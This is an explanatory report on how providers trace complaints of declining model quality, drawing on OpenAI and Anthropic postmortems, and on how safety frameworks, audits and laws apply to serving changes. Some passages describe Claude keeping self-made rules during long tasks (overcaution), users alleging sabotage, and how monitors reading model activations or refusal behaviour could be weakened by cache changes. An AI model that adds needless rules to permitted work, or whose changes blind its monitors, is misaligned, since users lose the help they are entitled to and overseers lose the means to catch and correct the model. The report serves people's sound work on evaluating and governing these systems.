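Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured how people's standards rise. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and either pick a winner, call a tie or reject both as bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 percent. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their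 first recorded vote. But among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed about the same.

A company can change the kernels under a dated model, so the serving stack may change even when the model version doesn't. But the rise appeared in 17 of 18 frequently judged models, including companies' dated versions and open-weight models, so serving faults are an unlikely explanation. The study can't separate higher standards from closer scrutiny of the answers. Its voters chose to take part, and may be more demanding than ordinary users.

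A provider can correct for rising standards by keeping a reference model on a stack that nobody changes. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Suppose people in blind tests reject 12 percent of the production model's answers in March and 16 percent in April, while the rejection rate for the reference model rises from 12 to 13 percent. Higher standards or harder questions probably account for one point of the production model's four-point increase, and engineers need to explain the other three.

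Side-by-side comparison is a more direct test. Evaluators show people two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, one from the current stack and one from the reference stack, with both stacks running the same weights. Higher standards affect both answers equally, so each stack should win about half the time if nothing has changed. With 2,200 votes, excluding ties, evaluators have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift to 53–47.

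Timing also helps identify the cause of complaints. At the rate measured on Chatbot Arena, rising standards would add about 0.4 points in a week, so a sudden jump of several points needs another explanation. A slow decline is harder to interpret. Anthropic says its three changes to Claude Code affected different groups on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

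### From a complaint to a cause

The procedure below is recommended practice, based partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the investigations described later.

The support team should first save each example, including the request, answer, settings, time and session ID. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one reply asks users to reproduce the problem in a new chat, copy the affected session's ID and send details with the /feedback command. Users should also report problems that disappear in a new chat. Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning only in sessions idle for over an hour, so a new session would not have shown the problem.

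Engineers use the identifier to look up the model, software version, feature flags, route and hardware behind the answer, then compare the reports with ordinary traffic. Suppose they have 200 reports, and one hardware pool handles 5 percent of requests. About 10 of the reports should involve that pool by chance. If 40 do, engineers should look there first. If the reports have nothing in common, there may be several faults or none.

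Asking the model why it failed is a poor substitute for these records. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and a few posted its admissions as proof. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, in *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude invents rules for itself"), cites a reply by Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, who pointed out that the model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

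Next, engineers list every change that was live when the first example appeared, including experiments, prompt edits and new versions of any program on users' computers. They then try to reproduce the problem on the same configuration, with enough attempts to catch an intermittent fault. If a fault spoils 5 percent of the answers to a prompt, engineers who try five times have a 77 percent chance of not seeing it. They need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

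Once engineers can reproduce a fault, they can switch off half the suspect changes at a time, which finds one cause among 16 changes in four rounds. This works only if a single change causes the fault by itself. Anthropic's instruction to write less caused problems in combination with other prompt changes, so engineers who had removed those changes first might have wrongly ruled it out.

If engineers suspect a change that they can safely undo, they should roll it back without waiting for the search to finish.

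The provider should also tell users about a quality problem before it knows the cause. In September 2025, Anthropic opened an incident on its status page while it was still investigating. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the affected models and promised a technical account, then posted a link to it five days later. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on model gpt-5.5 in codex* (2026), which covers a disruption of about 50 minutes, is much less detailed. It reports a full recovery and gives no cause. That much detail may be enough for an outage, since users can see which requests failed. After a quality fault, they need dates and model names to know which earlier answers to check.

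### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. The Codex team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use of the agent or in its main product metrics, but assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. Tibo (2025) describes the results on the team's behalf in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

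OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers used. It extended the /feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also removed over 60 feature flags and began removing 80 more. Even ten on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations, so the removals left far fewer versions of the stack to consider. But each removal was also a serving change, and could have hidden or introduced a fault during the investigation.

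A separate team spent a working week only on proposing explanations, some of them about hardware, and testing them one by one. The team trained statistical models to relate users' hourly retention (whether they kept using Codex) to the hardware, software version, time of day and other features of their requests. Retention is weak evidence of quality, because people stop work for many reasons. But evaluations on each type of hardware also found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and OpenAI withdrew them.

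The clearest fault was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and responses sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

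Other problems came from how Codex handled long sessions. When a conversation nearly fills the space available, Codex has the model summarise it and then continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Users were triggering compaction more often, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session. OpenAI changed the code to avoid summarising earlier summaries and added a warning for users. The team also found that Codex sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which was risky if something interrupted it between the two steps.

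The engineers ruled out several other possible causes. They re-reviewed over 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens that versions from several months had sent to the engine. The only difference they found was two extra newlines around the description of the model's tools, which did not affect performance. Evaluations also ruled out web search and two months of prompt changes.

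Tibo concludes that no single large fault explained a steady decline. A combination of several small faults and changes in use seems a reasonable explanation, since users were also connecting Codex to more external tools. But the team could rule out only the causes it had tested.

### A fault the investigation missed

While the investigation was under way, Codex had another fault that slowed some users' work. John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, reported it in January 2026. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he traces it to a security change that OpenAI merged on 30 September 2025 and released the next day.

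The fault involved environment variables, named settings that one program passes to the programs it starts. Some specify where to find shared libraries, such as fast routines for mathematics or for using a GPU. Codex's command-line program deleted these variables before its main code began. On machines that relied on them, the tools that Codex started couldn't find the fast libraries and used slower ones without reporting an error. The same tools worked normally when a user started them from a terminal.

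In Fitch's test, a calculation took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. He also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for GPU work, but doesn't give timings for these. He filed his report on 8 January, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 101 days after it merged the original change.

OpenAI's records confirm the main points. Its release notes for version 0.80.0 mention slowdowns of more than ten times and thank Fitch for the investigation. In the description of the fix, OpenAI's engineers explain that they had added the protection as a precaution, without a known security problem to solve. They removed it from the command-line program and kept it in a separate proxy. Nothing in these records supports Fitch's claim that the fault was the main obstacle to effective subagents (helper agents that Codex starts and controls).

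The fault can't explain the first complaints, because they began about two weeks before the change. It may have contributed to some complaints in October, when users said tasks were taking much longer while OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. A slow tool on the user's own computer would produce that pattern, although nobody has published data connecting the two.

OpenAI evaluated every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including the affected ones, and found no regression, presumably because the evaluation tasks didn't need the missing libraries. Fitch recommends an automated test that checks whether a program started by Codex receives the right environment variables. The test would take seconds and wouldn't require a model.

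The change also shows a weakness in sorting changes by purpose. An agent reads the results of its tools and reacts when they are slow or fail, so reviewers should treat a change to the tools' environment as able to alter outputs. A security team could easily overlook this and answer "no" when asked whether deleting a few variables might alter the model's answers.

### Three changes that passed review at Anthropic

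Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026 is more useful on the review process, because it describes the checks that each change passed.

| Change to Claude Code | Checks it passed | Why they didn't prevent the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, 4 March to 7 April | Internal evaluations and tests | They showed a slight loss of intelligence, and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind |
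| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour, 26 March to 10 April | Several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff | The fault needed an idle session and crossed the boundary between several systems |
| Instruction to write less, 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations | The evaluations were too narrow to detect the loss |

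Anthropic meant the idle-session change to reduce the processing needed when a user returned to a conversation after an hour. By then, the service has usually dropped the conversation from its cache and has to process all of it again. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, explained on Hacker News that in an extreme case a user might return to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and use up much of their allowance with one message. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

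Instead, the program cleared the older reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the model could lose its reasoning from the current task too. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated clearing also stopped the service from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. Engineers would have missed a useful clue if they had treated the forgetfulness and the shrinking allowances as separate problems.

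The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wrote it for Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Engineers later found a 3 percent drop for both Opus models on one evaluation in a broader set. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many others showed no change, so the figure is a poor guide to the average loss for users.

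*GPT-5.5 Lands, DeepSeek V4 Undercuts Everyone & Claude Code Ships a Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that Cherny called this probably the most complex investigation of his time on the team, because it had many confounders and the causes weren't obvious. Anthropic says it immediately ruled out its API and inference layer, but engineers still had to separate three faults that partly overlapped in time.

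### Which corrections prevent the next fault?

Some of the companies' corrections would stop a similar fault before release. Others would only help engineers notice it sooner.

| Correction | Company | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing older hardware and repairing the sampling code | OpenAI | Removes known causes |
| Removing feature flags | OpenAI | Prevents some faults by reducing the number of configurations |
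| Tracing feedback to the exact hardware | OpenAI | Speeds up diagnosis |
| A permanent team for Codex's performance in real use | OpenAI | Speeds up detection |
| More staff on the public version | Both | Speeds up detection |
| A broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change | Anthropic | Prevents harmful prompts, if the evaluations can detect the harm |
| Limiting model-specific changes to the intended model | Anthropic | Prevents damage to other models |
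| More code for the automated reviewer to read | Anthropic | Prevents some faults that cross between systems |
| Soak periods and gradual rollouts | Anthropic | Limit the harm and speed up detection |

Anthropic's corrections deal best with the prompt instruction. A wider set of evaluations found the loss, so running those evaluations before release might have prevented the problem. Limiting the instruction to Opus 4.7 would also have protected the two older models.

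The case for better code review is weaker. Anthropic gave its automated reviewer the code changes behind the idle-session fault, along with the other code needed for context. The reviewer found the fault when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. This trial covered only one fault, in changes Anthropic already knew were bad, and Anthropic doesn't report false alarms. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the faulty change. An automated test that leaves a session idle for an hour and then sends several messages would check for this fault more directly, but Anthropic doesn't list one among its corrections.

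None of these corrections would settle a disagreement like the one over reasoning effort. A gradual rollout might have shown Anthropic how strongly users objected before everyone had the new default, but someone would still have had to weigh those objections against the benefit of shorter waits.

OpenAI removed the causes it found but said less about its reviews. Its account of the sampling bug doesn't explain how the code passed testing or which new test would catch a similar error. Staff who use the public setup are more likely to notice problems, but they might still have missed the environment-variable fault, which also required a particular arrangement of libraries on an employee's computer.

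A provider can test its corrections by putting the old fault into an isolated copy of the stack and running it through the revised process. The provider has improved prevention if a test before release stops the fault, but has at best improved detection if the fault reaches a simulated canary group. Engineers should also try a few variations, such as a fault that appears after a day instead of an hour, because a test written for one incident may detect only that incident.

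### Later incidents

Providers have published less about later incidents. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, reports that OpenAI's head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours. The next day, he said the repair was complete. This second-hand report is not enough to judge how the bugs passed review.

An outside check of these complaints was too small to settle them. *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* (bisonbear, 2026) compared the model with an earlier run on 21 programming tasks. The model solved 18, down from 19, which bisonbear calls a real regression in direction but not a broad collapse. The test doesn't establish a real regression, because with 10 percent disagreement between runs, 21 tasks can reliably detect only drops of about 19 percentage points or more. The results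 also appeared two days after the announced repair, so the later run may have tested the corrected service.

Users of the GLM-5 models, developed by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in complex programming tasks, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. The company traced the anomalies to the heavy load of serving many agents at once. Engineers could easily miss such a fault if they replayed a single request on a lightly loaded server.

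In June 2026, Anthropic had to explain hidden safeguards it had deliberately added to its new model, Claude Fable 5, which limited the model's usefulness for some AI research. Willison quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's reversal on 10 June.

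In a statement that Willison also quotes, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower and let the company release the model sooner with few false positives. Anthropic called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", the same words it had used about Claude Code's reasoning effort. It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

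Hidden safeguards also make complaints harder to investigate. A user who receives a poor answer can't tell whether it comes from a fault, a policy or ordinary randomness, and support staff may not know either unless the change record covers the safeguard. Users may also keep suspecting a hidden safeguard after the policy has ended. РБК-Україна reports that during the November complaints, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team said some critics were relying on Fable 5's outdated system card. He denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and blamed overcaution, in which the model keeps following rules it has made for itself during a long task. If he is right, the fault is in the model's behaviour and not in the serving stack, but his posts contain much less evidence than a postmortem would.

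### What a useful postmortem contains

Customers read a postmortem to find out which of their work to check and whether the fault is likely to return. They need to know when each fault started and ended for every affected model and product, and what share of requests it affected. The company should also explain how the fault worked, who noticed it, and why each test or review failed to catch it. It should name a responsible team and a deadline for every correction, and state what it still doesn't know.

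Anthropic's April account dates events and explains the failed checks well, but it omits the number of sessions that lost their reasoning. OpenAI's Codex account gives the share affected by the sampling bug but no starting date, and it doesn't measure the effect of the older hardware. It does describe the explanations that engineers rejected, which is valuable because readers can see where the team looked. Fitch's later discovery shows why the gaps matter. OpenAI expected to release its fix for the sampling bug within a couple of days and gave similar time frames for a few other fixes, but Anthropic set no dates for the corrections it promised.

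Even a detailed account depends on what the company chooses to include. InfoQ reports that Reddit users pointed out that Claude Code passes some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect, which the April postmortem doesn't discuss. A commenter on Hacker News doubted that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning mainly to reduce waiting times, and suspected that it wanted to save money. The company was short of computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* puts the recent availability of Anthropic's API at 98.95 percent, which would mean about seven and a half hours of downtime in a month. The shortage gave Anthropic a motive to save resources but doesn't show that it made the change for that reason. Saving computation would also have made replies faster and users' allowances last longer.

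A company can also define its terms in its own favour. In April, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. It had deliberately chosen a default setting that showed slightly lower intelligence in its own tests, though it could reasonably say that it had changed only the setting and not the model. That distinction was harder to defend seven weeks later, when it released Fable 5 with hidden limits.

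Outside evidence can test parts of such an account. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. InfoQ considers the symptoms consistent with Anthropic's three causes, although the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims. Session files can show that behaviour changed, but to find the cause, an investigator usually needs the provider's records of what it changed.

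Companies should keep earlier versions of a postmortem available so that readers can see any corrections. The web page of Anthropic's April account has a modification date of 18 October 2026, but it appears only in the page's code, where few readers would look. The page may have been edited only because it moved to a new address. A dated note would make the reason clear, and the company could also use it to report which of its promised corrections it had completed.

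## What company policies, standards and laws require

Moving a KV cache from 16 to 8 bits would trigger few formal duties for a provider in December 2026. Most policies and laws on advanced AI apply when a company releases a new model or when a model becomes more dangerous, and storing numbers less precisely gives a model no new knowledge. The change can still matter under these rules because a company that releases a powerful model usually explains why its safeguards are good enough, and that explanation may no longer be true if the new cache makes the model refuse less.

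The rules also cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Such a policy does not cover a serving change that makes a model's legal advice slightly worse, no matter how many people read the advice.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

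Under its framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Staff record the results of capability tests in a Capabilities Report, and the case that the safeguards are adequate in a Safeguards Report.

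OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. This includes a significant change in an existing model's "deployment conditions" if the change means that the Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. The framework can therefore apply to a change that doesn't alter the weights. A change to the cache format is much less conspicuous than these examples, and someone would have to argue that it is significant enough to count.

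A footnote is more relevant to the cache. If OpenAI distils (trains another model to imitate), fine-tunes or quantizes a model that it has already found to be below High, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. This is sensible as far as capability goes, but the footnote doesn't exempt models that have reached High, whose refusals matter most. It's also unclear whether a model with a smaller cache counts as quantized, since its weights keep their old format.

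For a model at High, the cache matters mainly because of the Safeguards Report. Such a report can rely on a claim of robustness, meaning that malicious users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. If the 8-bit cache turns some refusals into answers, this claim becomes weaker even though the model's capabilities stay the same. OpenAI's capability evaluations would not reveal the problem, because the company runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses. To find it, evaluators would have to repeat the safeguard tests.

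OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. This covers failures from any cause, including a serving change, but the company only has to act once it has that evidence. If nobody ran a refusal test on the new cache, it might not have the evidence that would require a review.

When it's unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several functions, makes the final decision. The group only makes recommendations on whether safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. The framework's main text sets no procedure for bringing an infrastructure change to the group. An inference engineer who classed a cache as a memory optimisation could therefore release it in good faith without telling the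 group.

OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for deploying a model only when the deployment is major. A new cache format would hardly count as a major deployment, so customers probably wouldn't learn about it this way. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

OpenAI changed its procedures after one of its evaluations led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews would stop an unsafe new model, but changing the cache of a model that customers already use doesn't trigger them, because the model stays at the same stage. OpenAI also evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections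 suffice. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, so the group's involvement isn't guaranteed.

Some newer safeguards depend directly on the serving stack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever its Astra model uses tools.

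An 8-bit cache changes the internal values that such a detector reads. A detector tuned on the 16-bit stack might therefore miss some cases or raise more false alarms on the 8-bit one, even if the model's text were the same. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Engineers therefore have a good reason to reduce the compute that monitors use, and each reduction would itself be a serving change that affects a safeguard.

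The same post sets an unusually clear stopping rule. If the monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove the alarm false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers dangerous behaviour by a model, but a provider could apply it to releases too, pausing one when refusals fall unless staff can prove the alarm false. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together. That revision would be a good opportunity to explain how it treats changes to the serving stack.

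### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as existential threats. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, and the mitigations in place.

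Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. Adopting an 8-bit cache does not meet either condition.

However, the policy has a clause on mitigations that could apply. When a Risk Report describes a mitigation, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The next report has to discuss noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, and what they meant for overall risk. A fallback route that skipped the safeguard classifiers for a weekend could be a noteworthy deviation. So could a cache format that made the model refuse fewer requests about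 weapons, if somebody had measured the drop.

The policy also sets a minimum standard that engineers can test. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for such content. Evaluators could run the same attacks against the first version and against the current classifiers on the changed infrastructure. If the current classifiers caught fewer attacks, Anthropic would have fallen short of its plan.

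A report under this clause can come late. A Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months after publication. If Anthropic changed a mitigation the day after the coverage date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months. A faulty serving change usually needs a decision within hours, so the reports are more useful for reviewing the company's response afterwards.

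Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions and interprets the policy, and so would presumably decide whether a changed cache was noteworthy. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously to a recipient of their choice from those available.

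About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so the reviewer might confirm that the company tracked changes to its mitigations but wouldn't measure whether the model still refused the same requests.

Outside experts can go further when they review a Risk Report, because they comment on its evidence and reasoning. Such a review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers work from the report, so they would find a problem with the cache only if the report gave the test results or they thought to ask which stack the evaluations had used.

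### The rest of the industry

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed safety policies of this kind in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These policies often leave important steps to the company's discretion, which is understandable while the science is unsettled. As a result, two companies could treat the same serving change in opposite ways and both comply with their policies.

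A company may have an internal process for serving changes even if its policy doesn't mention one. Documents about catastrophic risk seldom describe engineering procedures, and Alibaba's detailed validation process became public through a technical paper. But customers can't rely on a process that nobody has described to them, or hold a company to it.

### Authorised changes and preserved behaviour

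Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period of months, while a Type I report covers only their design on a given date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites SOC 2 Type II audits and certification under ISO 27001, an information-security standard, as evidence that the company's security controls work.

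The SOC 2 criterion on change management, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, design, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures before implementing them. A new cache format is a change to software, so the criterion covers it if the audit includes the inference engine. In practice, the auditor samples changes and checks each one for a record, a test result and an approval by somebody entitled to give it.

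These documents show that the company authorised the change. They don't show whether the model still behaves as before, which the criterion covers only as far as the company's own objectives do. Those objectives usually concern security, availability and confidentiality. If a provider has never committed to keeping the model's refusals stable, the auditor may accept a test showing that the engine stays up and releases its memory.

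An auditor who picked the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt from xAI's log would have found no valid approval. Anthropic's change that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning gave users worse answers, but the file on it would probably have looked exemplary because the change had passed its reviews and tests.

Even the evidence on authorisation is limited, because auditors check only a sample of changes. Suppose a provider makes 6,000 serving changes a year, 1 percent of them lack proper approval, and the auditor examines 25. The chance of finding at least one unapproved change is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent. A technical block on unapproved changes is worth more than the audit, because a clean sample shows that changes are normally approved but can't rule out that someone occasionally bypasses approval.

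ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations that follow it to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. They must also repeat their assessments of AI risk and of how a system affects people and society, both at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed. The standard lets each organisation decide which changes are significant. A provider could reasonably count every change in its safety tier as significant, or could equally decide that no change to a cache format is.

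An outside body can certify an organisation under ISO 42001. The certificate shows that the organisation has a management system and uses it, but does not show how often a particular model refuses requests. OpenAI describes its approach as informed by ISO 42001, which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified.

A provider can make both standards more useful by writing behavioural tests into the procedures that its auditors check. Its change procedure might state that nobody may release a change in the safety tier without a completed refusal test on the exact number format. The auditor would then look for the test as well as the signature. The provider would still need an outside evaluator to judge whether the 4,000 harmful requests were well chosen, because an accountant couldn't.

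### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. All providers, apart from some that release open models, must keep technical documentation up to date. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties continue after release, so a provider can't rely only on tests done at launch.

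The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, and the definition matters mostly for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's purpose. Providers can therefore plan some changes in advance, as makers of medical devices do. The main duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply in December 2026, and the definition doesn't specify what the provider of a general chat model must do about its cache.

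The EU published the final version of its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Under the safety chapter, a company submits a Model Report to the EU's AI Office explaining why it considers its model's systemic risks acceptable.

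To apply this chapter, OpenAI says it will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for considering the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. It may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

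The Code's wording is somewhat broader than these examples. It includes material changes in a model's propensities (what the model tends to do), and it mentions extra tools and more computing when the model is used as possible causes. Refusing harmful requests is a propensity, so a cache that weakened refusals would fit this wording well. Some product-layer changes, such as a much higher reasoning effort, would also fit.

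If a deliberate change triggers an update, a company that follows the Code must complete the new risk assessment before it makes the change available. The consequences for the 8-bit cache depend on its test results.

If the cache passes the refusal and classifier tests, the provider has no grounds to think its earlier justification has failed, and doesn't have to update the report. If the tests show a material loss, the provider has to reassess the risks before release or, more likely, repair the cache. A provider that never ran the tests could say it had no grounds for concern, but this would be hard to defend, because it also has a continuing duty to assess risk and published experiments have shown refusals disappearing under smaller caches.

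The provider makes this judgement first. For OpenAI's models in the EU, the responsible company is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk. The AI Office can question the conclusion later, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the AI Office can only ask about changes it knows about, and a new cache format leaves few public traces.

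OpenAI reconsiders the reports on its most capable models every six months, even if nothing has triggered an update. It can decide against an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception is poorly suited to serving changes because it depends on what a model can do, not on which requests it will comply with. Switching to an 8-bit cache could therefore qualify for the exception even if it weakened the model's safeguards.

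Providers can make the vague parts of these rules more precise. OpenAI says its written justification includes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The provider in the running example could add the condition that its refusal tests on a changed stack show an additional flip rate whose upper confidence limit is at least 0.5 percentage points. This would give "materially undermined" a definite meaning for this kind of change, using a number the evaluators already measure. Such a condition would fit into a document like METR's (2025) sample framework for a hypothetical developer, which is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter and which companies may copy freely. METR warns that its sample may not fully comply with the Code.

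Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Storing the cache in 8 bits requires no training, so a company that hosts another developer's open-weight model could weaken the model's refusals this way without taking on a provider's duties, and the original developer may not know about the change.

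### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All covered developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

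The statute requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company determines when it has modified a model enough to require a new report, but it doesn't define how much modification is substantial. The company therefore writes the test and applies it to its own changes, but it risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its published framework.

The first question about the 8-bit cache is whether the provider has modified the model at all. The weights are the same, so a company could reasonably conclude that storing intermediate results in a new way does not create a new version. This reading seems right if the cache passes its tests, but it is less convincing if refusals fall sharply, because the public would then be using a system that behaves differently from the model described in the transparency report. The law also forbids materially false or misleading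 statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, so a company that knew its safeguards had weakened would be unwise to keep repeating the old description.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both SB 53 and the European Code. The document has no separate definition of a substantial modification. It comes closest in its list of reasons for updating a Model Report, which applies to models under the EU Act, and in its triggers for lighter evaluations. A regulator could find these sufficient, but they would give an engineer little help in deciding whether a change to the cache format counts as a substantial modification.

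Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the company complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The promise about changed mitigations described above is in that voluntary policy. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require developers to update a model's system card after substantially modifying the model. The proposal doesn't specify when a change counts as substantial, so, like California's law, it would leave the case of the cache unresolved.

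The legal threshold for harm is lower than the one in OpenAI's own policy. For the California and EU rules, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A serving change could therefore matter under the law even if staff correctly decided that it fell outside the framework, so reviewers need to check it against both thresholds.

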